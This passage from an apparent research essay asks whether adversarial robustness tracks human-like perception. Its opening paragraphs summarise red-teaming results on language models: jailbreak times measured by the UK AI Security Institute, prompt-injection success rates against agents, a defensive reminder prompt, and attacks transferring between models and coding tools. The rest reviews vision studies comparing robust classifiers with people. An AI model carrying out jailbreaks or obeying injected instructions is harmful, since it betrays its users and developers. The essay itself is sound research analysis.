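In the first row, capability does nothing for robustness, and the most advanced companies put more effort into defence. In the last row, capability helps a great deal, but companies with more capable models neglect security. Nobody has measured effort on a common scale, so we cannot tell from the competitions which row is closest to the truth. The training budgets of ImageNet classifiers caused the same kind of problem, but researchers knew those budgets.

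Tests that hold capability fixed are more informative, and they suggest that defensive effort has a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute found that an expert could need much longer to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Davies put the times at five hours versus ten minutes. Companies have concentrated their defences on biology, but effort might not explain the whole difference, because requests with few harmless uses may also be easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

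On a selection of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues added a few sentences reminding them to follow only the user's original instructions. The average attack success rate against five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, with no change to the models. The effect on ordinary performance varied. Task completion under attack rose by 42.4 points for one model and fell by 16.9 for another. Resistance to these attacks could therefore be improved without making some models less useful, but others did become less useful.

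An attack's success rate also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded in their own test, using the same models inside two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the others would have failed on a second try even in the original test, because the researchers had selected them for having succeeded once.

These results may not measure what Carlini and colleagues had in mind in 2019, which was the difference between how people and machines reach decisions. We learn nothing about how a model generalises from a filter that blocks its dangerous answers, just as KataGo's hand-written code for ladders is not evidence that its network has learned how they work. A company could go from the bottom of the FAR.AI table to the top by adding better filters to the same model. The higher score would reflect valuable progress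 in security, but no change in how the model makes decisions.

We learn more from the fact that attacks succeed at all than from how often they succeed. A model that refuses a plain request and then grants the same request in a different form has not learned the rule as a person would understand it. It has learned to refuse particular versions, like the Go networks that learned to handle some rings and failed against the next. Attacks on the most robust model also worked on all the others, which suggests that current models share this weakness and that developers differ mainly in how many of the gaps they have closed. But none of the competitions tested people in the models' place, and people fall for fraudulent emails too, so we do not know how much people and machines differ here.

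A cleaner test of orthogonality would give base models of different ability the same safety training, leave out the filters, and attack each model adaptively. Among these studies, the comparison between the two sizes of Meta-SecAlign comes closest to that design, but two models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

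## Robust classifiers compared with human vision

The tests of language models did not include people, but vision researchers have shown attacked images to both people and classifiers. Their experiments test whether people are much more robust than ordinary classifiers, and whether more robust classifiers make decisions more like people do. Both claims are premises of the 2019 argument by Carlini and colleagues.

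### How robust people are

Human robustness is hard to define, because people decide what the correct label is. If someone with unlimited time looks at an altered photograph of a cat and calls it a dog, one could equally say that it now shows a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing 38 people photographs for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and asking them to choose between two classes. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original class, so a wrong answer counted as an error.

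Because nobody can compute gradients for a brain, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, hoping the changes would also work on people. They blurred the outer parts of the networks' input, as the eye does. The changes were as large as 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. As a control, they turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern had the same size and texture but almost no effect on networks.

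| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the upside-down pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

People were less accurate with the attack than with the upside-down pattern in 61 of 91 cases, where chance alone would give about half. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

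Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, quantify the effect in what appear to be the same data. Compared with the upside-down pattern, the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval), an effect of 0.66 standard deviations.

They then tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. In each of three experiments, almost 400 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. In one experiment, for example, people saw an omelette with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and chose which looked more like a cat. In other trials, they chose which looked more like the other class. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture. On average, they chose the version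 the networks favoured roughly 54% to 56% of the time.

Even changes of 2/255 had a small but reliable effect on people, of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the experiment with two target classes, people followed these changes on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A network not used to compute the attack followed them on 85.3%. People are clearly much more robust than standard networks, as the 2019 argument assumed, but they do not seem to ignore non-robust features entirely.

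Other evidence that people and fooled networks agree is more doubtful. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that this agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance once the choice of images and possible answers was controlled for. People may have made educated guesses from colours and other superficial features. That objection has less force against the paired comparisons, where both pictures show the same object and differ only slightly.

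### Attacking people through robust networks

These attacks all used standard or mostly standard networks as stand-ins for the brain. A poor stand-in will miss changes that would work on people, so the results may overstate human robustness. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks instead. They limited each change to a Euclidean length of 30, which would move every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps if spread evenly. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

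Image changes computed with a standard ResNet50 hardly affected people's answers. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. The attacks' effect on people's answers varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

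This is strong evidence that adversarial training makes a network sensitive to changes that also matter to people, but weaker evidence that people are fragile, because changes with a length of 30 may alter the right answer as well. They are about five times as large as the largest change that a limit of 4/255 permits, and even some attacks on CIFAR-10 images altered the right answer. Changes also typically had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as those of a second robust network.

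Gaziv and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10 in Euclidean length. The network trained with a budget of 3 was the most effective guide for changing images to influence people, so influence did not rise steadily with robustness. A budget of 1 gave much weaker effects, and a budget of 10 gave somewhat weaker disruption for changes of the same size.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

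An attack checks whether a network changes its answer when it should not. A network can also fail to respond to differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with metamers, a term from colour vision for physically different lights that look identical. They made metamers for a network as follows:

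1. Record the network's activity at a chosen layer when it processes a photograph.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces almost the same activity at that layer.
3. Check that the network gives the result the same label as the photograph, then ask people which of 16 categories it belongs to.

Many metamers from the late layers of standard networks looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues compared with its standard version. Training on random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs.

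Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with how recognisable the metamers were. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.64, which includes both no correlation and a fairly strong one.

Two modified versions of AlexNet show that similarly robust networks can differ in how human-like their processing is. One avoids distortions that arise when a network shrinks an image, and the other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at its middle layers.

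People recognised a network's metamers well when other networks did too. This suggests that many unrecognisable metamers come from quirks of a single network, and that adversarial training removes some of those quirks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a link that continues among robust networks. They adjusted random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class. After repeating this many times, they measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. One of their measures is

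$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, after choosing directions in which the images vary independently of one another. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

Natural photographs of one class have a value of about 10, compared with about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network. Across 18 networks, the value fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise-like pictures, whereas one with 71% produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

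The method itself may produce part of this correlation. A fragile network becomes confident after a slight change to the noise, so the final images remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. The measure would then partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. The recognisable animals are better evidence of a resemblance to human vision, though they appeared only for a few classes.

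### 1,008 images that divide robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues tested directly whether robust classifiers and people put images in the same categories. They used the four ImageNet classifiers with a training budget of 4/255 whose clean and robust accuracies rose together. They searched for new images to which two of the classifiers assigned different categories with high confidence, instead of altering photographs.

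They chose eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair of classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, they assigned a class $A$ to one and a different class $B$ to the other. A search program then adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator to find an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to class $A$. The total is 0.21 if both classifiers give their assigned class a probability of 0.9, but 2.31 if one gives 0.99 and the other only 0.1. It is therefore low only when both are confident in their assigned classes. There were three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in all.

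Sixty people then classified the images without a time limit. Each person saw 168 of them, and ten different people judged each image. For each image, participants chose between the two classes on which the classifiers disagreed, without knowing where the choices came from.

| Prediction of one person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
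| The same four, on images made with the other classifiers | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another participant, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.9% |

The figures in the top row look like a complete failure to match human judgment, but their average could not have been anything other than 50%. There were two possible answers and the two classifiers always disagreed, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of answers that match classifier $i$ on images dividing it from classifier $j$, then $a_{ij}+a_{ji}=1$. Each classifier's score is its average over three such pairs, so the average of all four scores is

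$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}+a_{ji})=\frac{6}{12}=50\%$$

The individual scores could still have differed. In simulations where people's choices followed one of the four classifiers, apart from realistic variation between people, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. The nearly equal scores therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest, but they do not measure how far all four were from people.

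When two classifiers disagree about an image, they cannot both be right. When all ten people gave the same answer, at least one robust classifier therefore confidently contradicted them. Even on these unanimous images, each classifier agreed with people close to 50% of the time, so unclear pictures do not explain the conflicts. But Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which the classifiers disagreed, so we cannot infer from the experiment how common such images would be among ordinary photographs.

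The 17 other classifiers provide stronger evidence. Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images, so nothing forced their average towards 50%. These classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Their agreement with people exceeded 50% by a little over half as much as people's agreement with one another did.

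Even this comparison may favour people somewhat. At least nine of the 17 classifiers are Swin or ConvNeXt networks, as are two of the four that the search exploited, so they may share some of those two classifiers' weaknesses. Nobody searched for images on which people would disagree with each other.

### Does more robustness bring more agreement?

Among the 17 classifiers, neither clean accuracy, robust accuracy nor model size correlated significantly with agreement with people. The six rank correlations between these three properties and two measures of agreement ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.49 or below about −0.49 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

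The same sample was large enough to show a correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. The rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.74, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.90. These models were all developed for the same budget of 4/255, so this supports the earlier finding that more accurate designs are also more robust when the budget is fixed. Models that scored higher on both measures did not agree noticeably more with people.

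Reznik and colleagues tested no standard classifiers, so they could not determine whether adversarial training had brought their networks closer to human vision. Earlier work by Golan and co-authors, which they cite, suggests that it does. Golan and co-authors used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes to make images that standard and robust networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust networks. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable.

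### Beyond the perturbation budget

Adversarial training controls a classifier's outputs only close to the training images. For an ImageNet picture, a budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most 6.1, while Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130. The protected region around a photograph thus extends less than 5% of the way to a typical other photograph. Beyond that region, the training objective does not directly determine where one category should end and another begin. Robust classifiers can therefore be as sensitive to small changes as people are and still classify the unfamiliar images that Reznik and colleagues generated differently from people.

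A classifier can even be too robust, keeping its answer when a small change to an image makes people see a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this problem worse. Some of the models came with a mathematical proof that their answer would not change, so they were certain to misclassify these altered images.

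Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to images until the object was lost in coloured noise, yet the network still gave its original answer. Adversarial training did not stop the attack. The evidence about people is thin, since it comes mainly from other networks used as substitutes and a pilot with five participants. But one would expect this failure from training that only penalises a network for changing its answer when the image changes slightly.

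Robustness and human-like perception overlap most clearly in how a classifier responds to small changes. In that respect, moving from ordinary to adversarial training is the kind of progress described in the 2019 argument. Among classifiers that are already robust, a higher robustness score is much less certain evidence of such progress. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 42% to 64% among the 17 ImageNet models, but higher accuracy came with no detectable gain in agreement with people.
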